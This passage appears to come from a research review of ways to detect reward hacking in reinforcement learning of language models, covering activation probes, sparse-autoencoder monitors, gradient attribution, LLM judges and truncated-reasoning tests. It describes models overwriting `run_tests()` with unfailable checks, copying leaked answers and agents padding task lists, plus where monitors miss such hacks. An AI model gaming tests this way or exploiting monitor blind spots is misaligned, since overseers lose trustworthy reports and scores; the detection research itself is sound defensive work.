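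Wu and Tang looked for directions in the activations that represent three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. For each concept they wrote 80 pairs of similar sentences, none about coding. In one shortcut pair, a worker whose score depends on closing support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. They built and used each direction as follows:

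1. Run both sentences of 60 pairs through the model and record the activations at the last token, in layers 60–75% of the way through the network.
2. Average the differences: d = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ comes from the sentence that expresses the concept and h⁻ from its partner. Subtracting removes most of what the two sentences share, such as their subject.
3. Check the direction on the remaining 20 pairs. The sentence expressing the concept had the larger projection h · d in all 20, for every concept.
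4. Score each rollout by projecting its own activations: s = h · d.

The directions hardly changed during training. Directions from the starting model had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those from the trained models, whether or not the trained models had learned to hack. Comparing activations from different training steps is therefore less of a concern.

The shortcut score rose with the hacking rate and stayed flat in runs where the model couldn't overwrite the tests. A randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen rollout without a hack 97% of the time. For control directions representing verbosity, formality and code style, the figure was 51–57%, close to chance. Deception was a weaker signal, with considerable overlap between hacks and other rollouts. Evaluation awareness rose moderately in Phi-4-mini but hardly at all in Llama.

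Wu and Tang suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunism and less as deceit. A simpler explanation may be that the shortcut direction is just the closest match to the behavior. The shortcut sentence pairs describe people gaming a metric, which is reward hacking in another setting, while many deception pairs describe hidden agendas. Wu and Tang also used labeled rollouts to learn which of the three directions worked, and a defender without labels would have had to guess.

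### Three phases of hacking

In roughly the first ten steps of these runs, a large share of rollouts already tried to hack the reward by replacing the tests, but usually with new checks that their own solutions failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the policy mostly attempted real solutions, few of which worked. It then went back to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail, and this exploit dominated the rest of training. The pattern appeared in both models with five different random seeds.

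A shortage of reward for honest solutions seems to cause the return to hacking. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner under a lower limit.

Some poisoning detectors rely on bad samples being a minority. Attempts to replace the tests were common at the start, then rarer, then common again, so this assumption could fail, hold and fail again within one run.

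### Using the score to change the reward

Wu and Tang also used the shortcut score to discourage hacking, a method they call advantage modification. They first compare each rollout's score with the average s̄ and standard deviation σ_s of its group:

z = (s − s̄) / max(σ_s, 0.1)

They then lower the reward R of every rollout with a positive z, and GRPO calculates the advantages from the new rewards. One version subtracts a penalty, and the other multiplies the reward by a factor:

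Subtraction: R′ = R − αz

Scaling: R′ = R(1 − α / (1 + e^(−z)))

The paper describes s as coming from the last token of the prompt. That can't be quite right, because rollouts in a group share a prompt and would all have the same score. Presumably s comes from the response.

The table gives results for α = 2. Wu and Tang measured hacking with write access to the tests and problem-solving without it.

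| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacks | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: hacks | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Score subtracted | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward scaled | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No write access in training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

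Subtraction did much worse than scaling because it can leave a hack with more reward than an honest failure. For example, subtraction reduces the reward for a successful hack with z = 1 from 3.5 to 1.5, while an honest failure that compiles gets 0.5. Scaling reduces the hack's reward to about −1.6. At α = 1, however, scaling would reduce it only to 0.94, which is still more than an honest failure gets, and Phi-4-mini's hacking rate at that setting was 84.0%.

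Scaling with α = 2 therefore removes the whole reward, or makes it negative, for any successful rollout with an above-average score, including an honest one. This should hurt training when there are no hacks to suppress, but Phi-4-mini trained in that setting solved 15.0% of problems with the intervention and 15.2% without it. Comparing scores within a group also causes a problem if all 16 rollouts hack, because those with below-average scores keep their full reward and training favors the hacks that the direction detects least well.

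### Directions from labeled passages

Sentences about support tickets differ greatly from a coding agent's work. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) derived an activation direction from 24 long rollouts by Qwen3.5-27B on coding tasks with deliberately faulty tests. A language model labeled the passages in which the agent hacked and those in which it explicitly declined to. For each type of passage, the researchers calculated how its activations differed from those of other passages in the same rollout, which removes differences between tasks.

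The resulting "hack" and "decline" directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, perhaps because both kinds of passage occur when the agent is about to act. A detector that contrasts hacking with all other reasoning could therefore partly detect that the agent is about to decide. Meek and colleagues subtracted one direction from the other to remove what the two have in common. They also noticed that the projections tended to fluctuate sharply just before a hack, so averaging over a long rollout could hide the signal.

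### Scoring every token

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained a classifier that estimates the probability of hacking at every token. They fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit a grading rule.

They recorded both versions' activations in the last four layers and passed them through sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a list of features, about 8,000 here, of which only a few are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than the raw activations. They then reduced the features to fewer dimensions and trained a linear classifier to predict which version of the model had produced each token. The monitor averages the classifier's probabilities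 over tokens and layers and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the monitor on versions it had not been trained on, which were fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets. The table gives the monitor's F1 scores, with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers treated as the correct labels.

| Hacking examples in fine-tuning data | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
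|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The timing of the signal depended on the model. In Llama, it was strongest early in the written reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew toward the end. In Falcon, it also came late when the data contained few hacking examples, but it was spread more evenly when the data contained many. A monitor that reads only the start or end of a rollout would therefore work better for some models than others.

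*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training labels record which version of the model produced a text, not whether the text is a hack. The classifier might therefore be partly recognizing the style of the fine-tuning data. Its agreement with GPT-4o on the mixed versions suggests that it also detects hacking, but labeling individual rollouts from a single model would be a cleaner test.

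Jiang and colleagues did this with 173,561 coding rollouts from Qwen3-8B, using prompts that permitted shortcuts. GPT-5.4 labeled most of the rollouts, and a simple rule labeled the rest. Their main probe, a small classifier trained on activations, scores each token and averages the eight highest scores. To check that the probe wasn't just separating hard problems from easy ones, they compared hacked and honest rollouts on the same problem, a control that GRIFT's evaluation lacked. The probe ranked the hacked rollout higher 98.7% of the time, although simple checks of the final files did about as well.

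### What labels cost

| Method | What the defender supplies about hacking | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM distance | Nothing | Preference data and responses from before training |
| Shortcut direction | A concept, as 60 pairs of sentences | A way to choose the right concept |
| Meek and colleagues' direction | Labeled passages from 24 rollouts | Passages in which the agent declines to hack |
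| Sparse-autoencoder monitor | A dataset of hacking examples | Two fine-tuned versions of the model |
| Jiang and colleagues' probe | 26,329 labeled shortcuts among 133,009 training rollouts | A judge to label them |

The last of these methods, the labeled probe, is an ordinary classifier rather than a poisoning detector in the original sense. It learns from labeled examples, whereas spectral signatures and activation clustering need no examples of the poison. The probe works whether hacks are rare or common, and its labels supply the outside knowledge that Moya and colleagues proved the training record alone can't provide. But it relies on future hacks resembling the labeled ones.

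That assumption limits how useful a probe is, because a defender who has found enough hacks to label can often fix the loophole instead. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than intervening in a model's activations. A probe would be most valuable for catching hacks that nobody has found yet, but labels from known hacks help least with those.

A detector can miss hacks because of how its training labels define them. Jiang and colleagues trained some detectors only on shortcuts that succeeded, then tested them on all attempted shortcuts in problems with editable tests. These detectors ranked an attempt above an honest rollout only 13–65% of the time, where chance is 50%, compared with 95–99.8% for detectors trained on all attempts. A detector trained only on successes could therefore miss much of the first phase that Wu and Tang observed, when most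 attempts to replace the tests failed.

Detection can also become less accurate when the model changes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a linear probe on activations from before a model's update, using text the updated model had not written. The probe was worse at detecting hacks in the updated model than their own method, which compresses the activations before classifying them. Wu and Tang's stable directions are encouraging, but the policy's hacks can still change while a direction stays fixed.

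Jiang and colleagues tested detection of new hacks by leaving one family of shortcuts out of training. The detection score remained at 0.99 for shortcuts in the solution itself, such as hard-coded answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.76–0.82 for tampering with the tests. In a new coding environment, one version of the probe scored 0.92 and another only 0.63. Jiang and colleagues had selected the weaker version because it did best in cross-validation on the original training data, so success on known hacks was a poor guide to which version would work on new ones.

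## Can gradients show which rollouts taught the model a behavior?

Data attribution methods estimate how each training sample changed the model's behavior, including whether training on a particular rollout made the model hack more. A probe trained on known hacks can only show whether a new rollout resembles those hacks.

A rollout can look like a hack without teaching the model to hack. If all 16 rollouts for a prompt redefine `run_tests()` and earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero, so the model learns nothing from them. A failed attempt to replace the tests also looks like a hack, but if other rollouts in its group succeed, its advantage is negative and training discourages it.

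The most direct way to test whether the suspected rollouts caused the hacking is to retrain the model without them and see whether it hacks less. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so most attribution methods use gradients to estimate the result. These estimates have helped researchers choose which data to drop, but there is little evidence so far that they can identify the rollouts that taught a particular behavior.

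### One training round at a time

TracIn, which compares a training sample's gradient with that of a target, assumes a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, training on a rollout changes the policy, which changes the rollouts it produces next. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by analyzing each training round separately. In each round, the policy collects a batch of data and is then updated on it several times, so the data stay fixed during those updates.

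They studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), the earlier method from which GRPO derives. In most of their experiments a training record z is a single action in a single situation, and its influence is

I(z) = Σⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇L(θⱼ, z)

Here θⱼ stands for the parameters at update j, L is the objective that training increases, and the sum covers the updates that used z. The target function f measures what the researcher wants to explain. A positive score means that training on z raised f. Hu and colleagues defined two targets:

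- **Action:** f = log π(a | s), the log-probability that the policy π takes action a in situation s.
- **Return:** f = the average of log π(a | s) · A(s, a) over the round's own data, where A is the estimated advantage. This rises when the policy favors actions that earn more reward than expected.

To investigate a hack, a defender could use the action target, with a definition of `run_tests()` as the action. The return target would probably be misleading because it uses the same rewards as training, so a hack that helps the policy earn reward counts as a good influence.

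In FrozenLake, a small grid game, Hu and colleagues compared each record's advantage with an estimate from many simulated continuations. The records with the worst return scores often had advantages with the wrong sign or a large error. A successful hack has no such error, because its advantage is accurate for the proxy reward and wrong only for the true reward.

Removing harmful records before each update still let training match ordinary PPO in 20–67% fewer rounds across six simple environments. Removing records at random did worse than removing none. Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. Filtering removed about half of the data and cut the total runtime to about a quarter of the original.

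Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, used trusted solutions as the target instead of the training reward. They scored each rollout by comparing its gradient with the average gradient on worked solutions that people preferred, then dropped the rollouts with negative scores and weighted the rest in proportion to their scores. On five models with one to eight billion parameters, this improved results by a statistically significant amount in 36 of 45 settings.

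This method comes closer to detecting implicit reward hacking. Moya and colleagues proved that a monitor needs knowledge from outside the training record, and the trusted solutions supply it. Among math rollouts with correct answers, the ones the method dropped more often contained flawed reasoning, such as logical errors or missing steps. But much flawed reasoning remained in the rollouts it kept. Those rollouts also tended to spell out their arithmetic step by step, so the score may partly measure how closely a rollout matches the style of the trusted solutions.

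### Later rollouts depend on earlier updates

A score for a single training round leaves out much of how a hack spreads. Suppose the policy redefines `run_tests()` in one of every 1,000 rollouts, and training on one such hack raises the rate to one in 500. The next batch will contain about twice as many hacks, and training will reinforce those too, so removing the original hack would also have prevented some of the later ones.

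Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, try to account for these later effects. They define a sample's influence as the change in the final policy's score on f if training were repeated without that sample, with newly collected data in later rounds. RL-IF estimates this change without the retraining. It follows δ, the small difference in the parameters that removing the sample would cause, through each later update:

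δ_new = A δ_old + B δ_start

The matrix A describes how the update would carry the difference forward if the data stayed the same. Liu and colleagues call this the optimization effect. The matrix B describes the sampling effect, which is how the difference at the start of the round, δ_start, changes which data the policy collects. The estimated influence is ∇f · δ at the end of training.

Measuring a sample's effect over a longer period can change whether it appears helpful or harmful. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, some samples that steadied the lander appeared harmful over a short period but helped in the long run.

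Liu and colleagues checked their estimates by removing sets of samples and retraining over two rounds. On two simulated robots, estimated and actual effects had correlations of 0.19 and 0.22, which are weak but higher than TracIn's 0.06 and 0.14. Even so, training with a filter based on RL-IF took 42.8% fewer rollouts on average than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance.

Leaving out the sampling effect barely changed the correlations. But the test covered only two rounds of robot control, which gives a rare behavior little time to spread, so it may miss the effect of hacks producing more hacks. The theoretical argument for ignoring the sampling effect also assumes that the learning rate shrinks after the sample is used. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sampling could matter more in other settings, and reward hacking is plausibly one of them.

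Exact answers are possible for very small agents. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) studied a simulated driver that stores the value of each action in a table. The researchers replayed its training log while removing a few bad experiences, or only the penalties attached to them. In 46 of 47 decisions, this made the driver choose the action that a failing policy had taken, and the median number of experiences involved was one. But the replay reused the original log, so it couldn't show how the driver's exploration would have changed.

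### BehaviorTrace: a test with a known cause

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution on a language model by planting a behavior whose cause was known. The framework, BehaviorTrace, uses GRPO to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write the made-up word "QZXBT" when a prompt contains "frobnitz".

The model first needed brief supervised training on ten examples of this response. It then trained for 1,000 GRPO steps, each with four prompts and four rollouts per prompt. During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts received a bonus reward of 8 if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

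Retraining confirmed that such rollouts mattered. In an earlier, closely matched setup, where the bonus applied throughout training, Nautiyal retrained the model without the boosted rollouts. The share of test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three random seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. The supervised examples had also taught much of the behavior, since in one run the model still wrote QZXBT for about 65% of the test prompts after the boosted rollouts were removed.

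In the main experiment, Nautiyal ranked all the training rollouts with several methods, took as many rollouts from the top of each ranking as there were boosted rollouts, and calculated the share that had received the bonus. One control ranked rollouts by the length of their gradient and used no information about QZXBT. The "trained window" in the table consists of the steps among the first 200 with a nonzero gradient. Each cell lists the results for the three seeds in order.

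| Ranking | Whole run | Trained window only |
|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.404, 0.383, 0.421 | 0.473, 0.451, 0.460 |
| TracInCP | 0.402, 0.392, 0.413 | 0.472, 0.452, 0.452 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422, 0.396, 0.385 | 0.466, 0.465, 0.450 |
| Chance | 0.094, 0.094, 0.086 | 0.472, 0.468, 0.432 |

The targeted methods mostly detected when the bonus was available rather than which rollouts received it. Over the whole run, they scored more than four times as high as chance, but gradient size alone did about as well and beat every targeted method on two of the three seeds. Choosing rollouts at random from the trained window would have scored higher still, at 43–47%.

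A baseline modeled on Hu and colleagues' local framework scored zero over the whole run because it covered only late rollouts, which came long after the bonus had ended.

The near-chance results within the trained window don't show that the gradients of individual rollouts lack useful information. The experiment recorded one gradient per step, so all the rollouts in a step had the same score. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have scored only 0.55–0.58.

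### Why gradient size pointed to the right steps

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four rollouts for a prompt contain QZXBT and would otherwise earn the same reward. Without a bonus, their advantages are zero and the group contributes no gradient. If two rollouts receive the bonus of 8, the average reward rises by 4 and the standard deviation is 4, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A bonus of 0.8 would give the same advantages.

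The size of a step's gradient therefore depends largely on how many groups had any variation in reward. The bonus created variation, so steps with boosted rollouts tended to have large gradients, whether or not those gradients pointed toward QZXBT. The two rollouts without the bonus also contain the word, but training makes them less likely.

A single successful hack on a hard grid puzzle gives its group of rollouts a gradient that it wouldn't otherwise have, but so does a single honest solution. A defender can therefore use gradient size to find prompts with mixed results, but not to tell which of them involve hacking.

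### Telling one rollout from another

To compare individual rollouts, Nautiyal generated new ones from the step-100 checkpoint and computed a separate gradient for each. The test measured how often a method ranked a rollout with QZXBT above one without it from the same group, where chance is 0.5. Because the new rollouts were not used in training, this tests whether gradients can be used to detect the behavior, but not whether they can identify the rollouts that taught it to the model.

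Fluency, measured as the average log-probability of a rollout's tokens, was a confounding factor. By step 100, 82–93% of the rollouts contained QZXBT, so the ones without it were unusual for the model. On seed 2, ranking rollouts by fluency scored 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for GAS. Fluency also did at least as well as the gradient methods on the other two seeds.

After Nautiyal adjusted for fluency, the results depended on the run:

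| Seed | Gradient direction (GAS) | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

Gradient direction failed on seed 0, and gradient size failed on seed 1. With a fresh set of rollouts from the same seed-1 checkpoint, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was not clearly better than chance. A researcher with only one run and one set of rollouts could have concluded either that a measure works or that it fails. The behavior also varied between runs, with the final models writing QZXBT for 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts.

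The gradients of the QZXBT tokens alone gave a more consistent signal. Their cosine similarity with a target built from places where the model had written QZXBT was 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 on the three seeds. With an artificial target, which put the word at the start of a reply, the similarity was −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111.

These few tokens have little effect on the gradient of a long response, which may explain why the signal was unreliable for whole rollouts. For the grid puzzle, a defender could compute the gradient of just the lines that define `run_tests()` and compare it with the gradient of the same passage in a known hack. However, QZXBT is a single token, and the model uses the same parameters to read and write it. Some of the similarity may come from those shared parameters, so an exploit made of many ordinary tokens could be harder to trace.

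### Does this undercut GRIFT?

The main finding, that gradient size can be mistaken for attribution, is only a small problem for GRIFT, which clusters rollouts by their gradients. GRIFT is meant to recognize hacks, not to find which rollouts caused later hacking. Its gradients leave out the advantage, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't affect them directly. GRIFT also divides each gradient by its length. Wang and colleagues found no clear difference in gradient size between hacked and honest rollouts.

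The rest of Nautiyal's checklist for attribution studies is still a useful test:

| Check | GRIFT |
|---|---|
| Compare with gradient size alone | Largely met, for the reasons above |
| Make sure that a good method could beat chance | Met, with a separate gradient for each rollout |
| Cover the parameters involved in the behavior | Uncertain, since it uses five layers |
| Build targets from real examples of the behavior | Not applicable, since it has no target |
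| Control for fluency | Still needed |
| Repeat with several training runs and fresh rollouts | Still needed |

Fluency could affect GRIFT's clusters even after GRIFT removes gradient length. Low-probability tokens tend to have larger gradients, so they have more effect on the direction of the response's gradient. If these tokens appear in different places in hacked and honest responses, the clusters might reflect that difference. A researcher could check how well average log-probability separates the two groups, then test GRIFT on hacked and honest rollouts with similar fluency.

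Wang and colleagues found that the clusters were stable when they changed the clustering algorithm's random seed. But that test reused the same rollouts, and in BehaviorTrace, new rollouts from the same checkpoint were enough to change the conclusion.

GRIFT's fine-tuning results provide some causal evidence. Comparing its filter with a random selection of correct answers is close to a retraining test for the removed rollouts as a group, but it can't show which individual rollouts were responsible.

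### When no small group of examples is responsible

Filtering works best when a behavior comes from a limited set of examples. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes such a case in the language model OLMo 2 7B. The model was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. After DPO, it complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, if the request came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

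Their method uses activations instead of gradients:

1. Collect prompts on which the model refused before DPO and complied afterwards. Subtract the average activations of the earlier response from those of the later one, and average the differences over prompts.
2. For each training pair, subtract the activations of the rejected response from those of the preferred one.
3. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between the vectors from steps 1 and 2.

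Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 preference pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. In many of these pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. A gradient method and a language-model judge did better when few pairs were removed but worse when 30,000 were removed. Both cost at least ten times as much to run.

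The same method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, although the researchers found no examples of this behavior in the training data. Removing up to 60,000 pairs with the probe method did not reduce the rate. Training on a random 75,000 pairs from one part of the dataset, less than 30% of the total, produced the full effect.

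The cause was which models had written the responses. In that part of the dataset, a large model wrote every preferred response and a much smaller, less sycophantic model wrote every rejected one. Each pair looked harmless, but together the pairs taught the trained model to be more like the large one. Training on that part alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training on it with the labels swapped gave 0.6%.

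In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee reported similar failures after supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3. They tested seven behaviors, including political lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10% of documents, ranked by gradients, activations, probes or a language-model judge, rarely worked better than removing documents at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

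Their methods worked better when the cause was concentrated in a subset of the documents. In a control experiment, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more broadly, with 6,000 harmless ones. When each method removed 6,000 documents, the judge removed 97.3% of the risky examples, the probe 76.4%, the gradient method 70.8% and random removal 50.3%.

Some reward hacking probably also comes from a small number of training examples, such as the few hacked ones in Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning data. But Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning often brings out behavior a model has already learned, and Wu and Tang's models were already trying to replace the tests when reinforcement learning began. In such cases, attribution might find the rollouts that reinforced the exploit, but not where the model learned to try it.

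## Do these detectors catch anything that reading the rollouts would miss?

Computing gradients or activations is worthwhile only if it exposes hacks that a check that takes less compute would miss. When the exploit is visible in the output, as with a fake `run_tests()`, a short program or a language model that reads the rollout often catches it just as well. Gradients and activations are more useful when hacked and honest rollouts look alike, for example when a model copies a leaked answer that is also correct.

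### When a string check is enough

An experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B shows how a detector can be nearly perfect and still add nothing to reading the rollouts. The experimenter trained the model on arithmetic with GRPO and planted a bug in the checker so that it also accepted the answer obtained by treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this exploit by itself. The experimenter then made the problems longer, printed the wrong but accepted number in the prompt as a previous attempt, and included an example of copying it. The hacking rate went from zero to 100% within about five training steps.

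Comparing the model's answer with the number in the prompt identified every hack. A linear probe on the activations ranked a random hack above a random honest rollout 99.8% of the time, and ranking by the size of the answer alone did so 98% of the time. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe ranked the hack higher only 56.5% of the time, where chance is 50%.

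The experimenter then tried to produce a better-disguised hack by rewarding only answers with at least four lines of working. The model solved the problems honestly instead of learning to fake the working, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

This was one tiny model, and the larger models that Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained did learn disguised hacks. A string check would fail on their leaked-answer problems because the leaked number was the correct answer, which honest solutions also produce. In the arithmetic experiment the leaked number was wrong, so a match revealed the hack.

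Simple rules can work on longer tasks if the defender knows the exploit. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, gave an agent a list of orders to match with delivery records. The agent's score was the share of listed orders it had marked complete, so it could cheat by removing orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence. The table shows how well different monitors did on 60 episodes.

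| Monitor | Exploits caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules, one for each trick | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 13 | 20 |

The rules had an advantage because they use the same definitions of cheating that produced the labels, so the difference between the two language models is more informative. Changing the smaller model's prompt only traded missed exploits for false alarms. The more capable model separated cheating from honest failure fairly well, though 14 exploits are too few for a precise estimate.

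### How well do language models read rollouts?

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents a harder test from Patronus AI, also called TRACE like the truncated-reasoning test. The Patronus benchmark contains 517 coding trajectories, 249 of them benign, and covers 54 types of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories and three software engineers checked them, so the hacks are realistic but invented, rather than produced by reinforcement learning.

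GPT-5.2 had the best results, with a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged one trajectory at a time and 63% when it compared several. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hacked and benign trajectories. Random guessing would score about 50% on a dataset this balanced, so 45% is worse than chance. Some of the low scores came from models being too reluctant to flag hacks. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 judged trajectories one at a time, it never flagged a benign one but missed a large share of the hacks.

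Comparison probably helps because an odd step stands out against ordinary work. GRPO already produces groups of rollouts for the same prompt, so a defender could easily supply them for comparison. But comparison also works better when hacks are a minority of the group. Deshpande and colleagues found that all the models became better at naming the type of hack as the benign share of a group rose from 25% to 90%, though they don't report this effect for the simpler task of detecting hacks.

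Models scored 0.6 to 0.95 at naming exploits that changed or targeted the tests, but at most 0.4 on categories such as leaked information and misused tools. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user had accepted the result or if the agent had been open about what it did.

Those models are about a year old, and newer results are better. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 responses from six datasets, including the Patronus benchmark. Qwen 3.5 Flash ranked a random hack above a random clean response 96.2% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did almost as well and flagged only 2.2% of clean responses.

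The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long tool-use trajectories, one of which was the Patronus benchmark. Gemini, reading one trajectory at a time, was still right 82.5% of the time on these two datasets. Even if all its mistakes were on Patronus, it would have classified about two thirds of the Patronus trajectories correctly. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so the improvement may owe as much to better instructions as to better models.

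Quan and colleagues also varied which parts of each response the reader could see. On a set of 800 responses, Qwen 3.5 Flash's ranking score was 97.7% with the full text, 95.0% without the written reasoning and 64.5% with the reasoning alone. Responses with little written reasoning would lower the last figure. Still, most of the evidence was in what the models did, so a reader can catch many hacks even when the reasoning conceals them.

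### When the text is not enough

Some rollouts don't contain the evidence a reader needs. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a language model that had the task, the agent's trajectory and the outcome, but no record of events on the host machine or of how the reward was produced. The model was right only 36.4% of the time on 40 trajectories. The majority verdict of three attempts missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. This is worse than guessing, so the sample probably contained unusually misleading cases, and the error rates may not be typical.

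Activations might not help with these cases either. The grading code determines whether an attempt to change the grade succeeded, and an agent's activations can't reveal a result that the agent never observed. Better records would be more useful than a probe. Kezendirane cites 96% accuracy for BenchShield's own detector, which uses evidence from the infrastructure.

A reader can also notice an exploit without recognizing it as cheating. In scripted episodes, Kezendirane's agent added irrelevant orders to its list and completed them, which raised the share of orders completed without progress on the real task. Gemini flagged none of the first five episodes and none of 25 more, even though its prompt defined manipulation as raising the score without corresponding progress. In 16 of its 20 judgments on the first five episodes, it accurately described the extra work. Gemini had the information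 it needed but misjudged it, so these misses give no particular reason to look inside the agent.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The truncated-reasoning test can catch hacks that look honest on the page, and it uses neither activations nor gradients. Wang, Joshi and colleagues designed it on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the task. If so, a hacking model should be able to earn the reward after only a small part of its written reasoning. The test works as follows:

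1. Cut the reasoning off at several points along its length.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately. For math problems, sample five answers.
3. Calculate the average reward at each point.
4. Plot this reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.
5. Flag the rollout if its area exceeds the average for the policy before reinforcement learning.

With five evenly spaced cutoffs, an honest rollout might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, which gives an area of roughly 0.36. A rollout that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an area of about 0.92.

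On math problems with leaked answers, the test reached an F1 close to 1.0, while a text monitor with 72 billion parameters reached about 0.7. On programming problems, the test beat a text monitor by about as much as in GRIFT's evaluation. The monitors are now old, and a current model might read the same rollouts better. Increasing the monitor's size from 14 billion to 72 billion parameters did not help much, though.

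Another experiment suggests that the monitors struggled because the exploits needed little written reasoning. When the leaked answer required some calculation, such as 3×3+3 in place of 12, the model had to work it out in writing, and the large monitor could catch the exploit. The monitor failed when the prompt gave the answer directly or when the verifier accepted any negative number.

The test can also fail. One small model learned to skip the reasoning entirely, which left nothing to cut. On multiple-choice questions a model can guess early, and on easy problems it may keep writing long after it has honestly found the answer, which raises its score. If the starting policy already hacks, the threshold will be too high.

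### Reading a whole training run

A shortcut can also be invisible in any single rollout but obvious over hundreds of training steps. Wang, Hao and colleagues studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) using CHERRL, a training environment where a language model judges answers against written criteria. They planted a known bias in the judge by adding 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular phrase.

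They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could date the start of hacking to the step at which the two scores had diverged and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings.

Their detector is an agent that reads the training log, which includes the prompts, answers, criteria and total scores, but not the planted bias or the score without the bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, measures how often it occurs, and narrows down when it began. The table compares the agent with a fixed monitor, which read three rollouts at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately.

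| Task and planted bias | Start of hacking (plausible range) | Log-reading agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions: chosen words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions: format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health: chosen phrases | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| Health: friendly tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| Health: self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

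The agent found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. The fixed monitor missed it in three, and showing it the scores didn't help. One of the planted biases rewarded closing phrases such as "feel free", which look harmless in a single answer and suspicious only when they spread across many.

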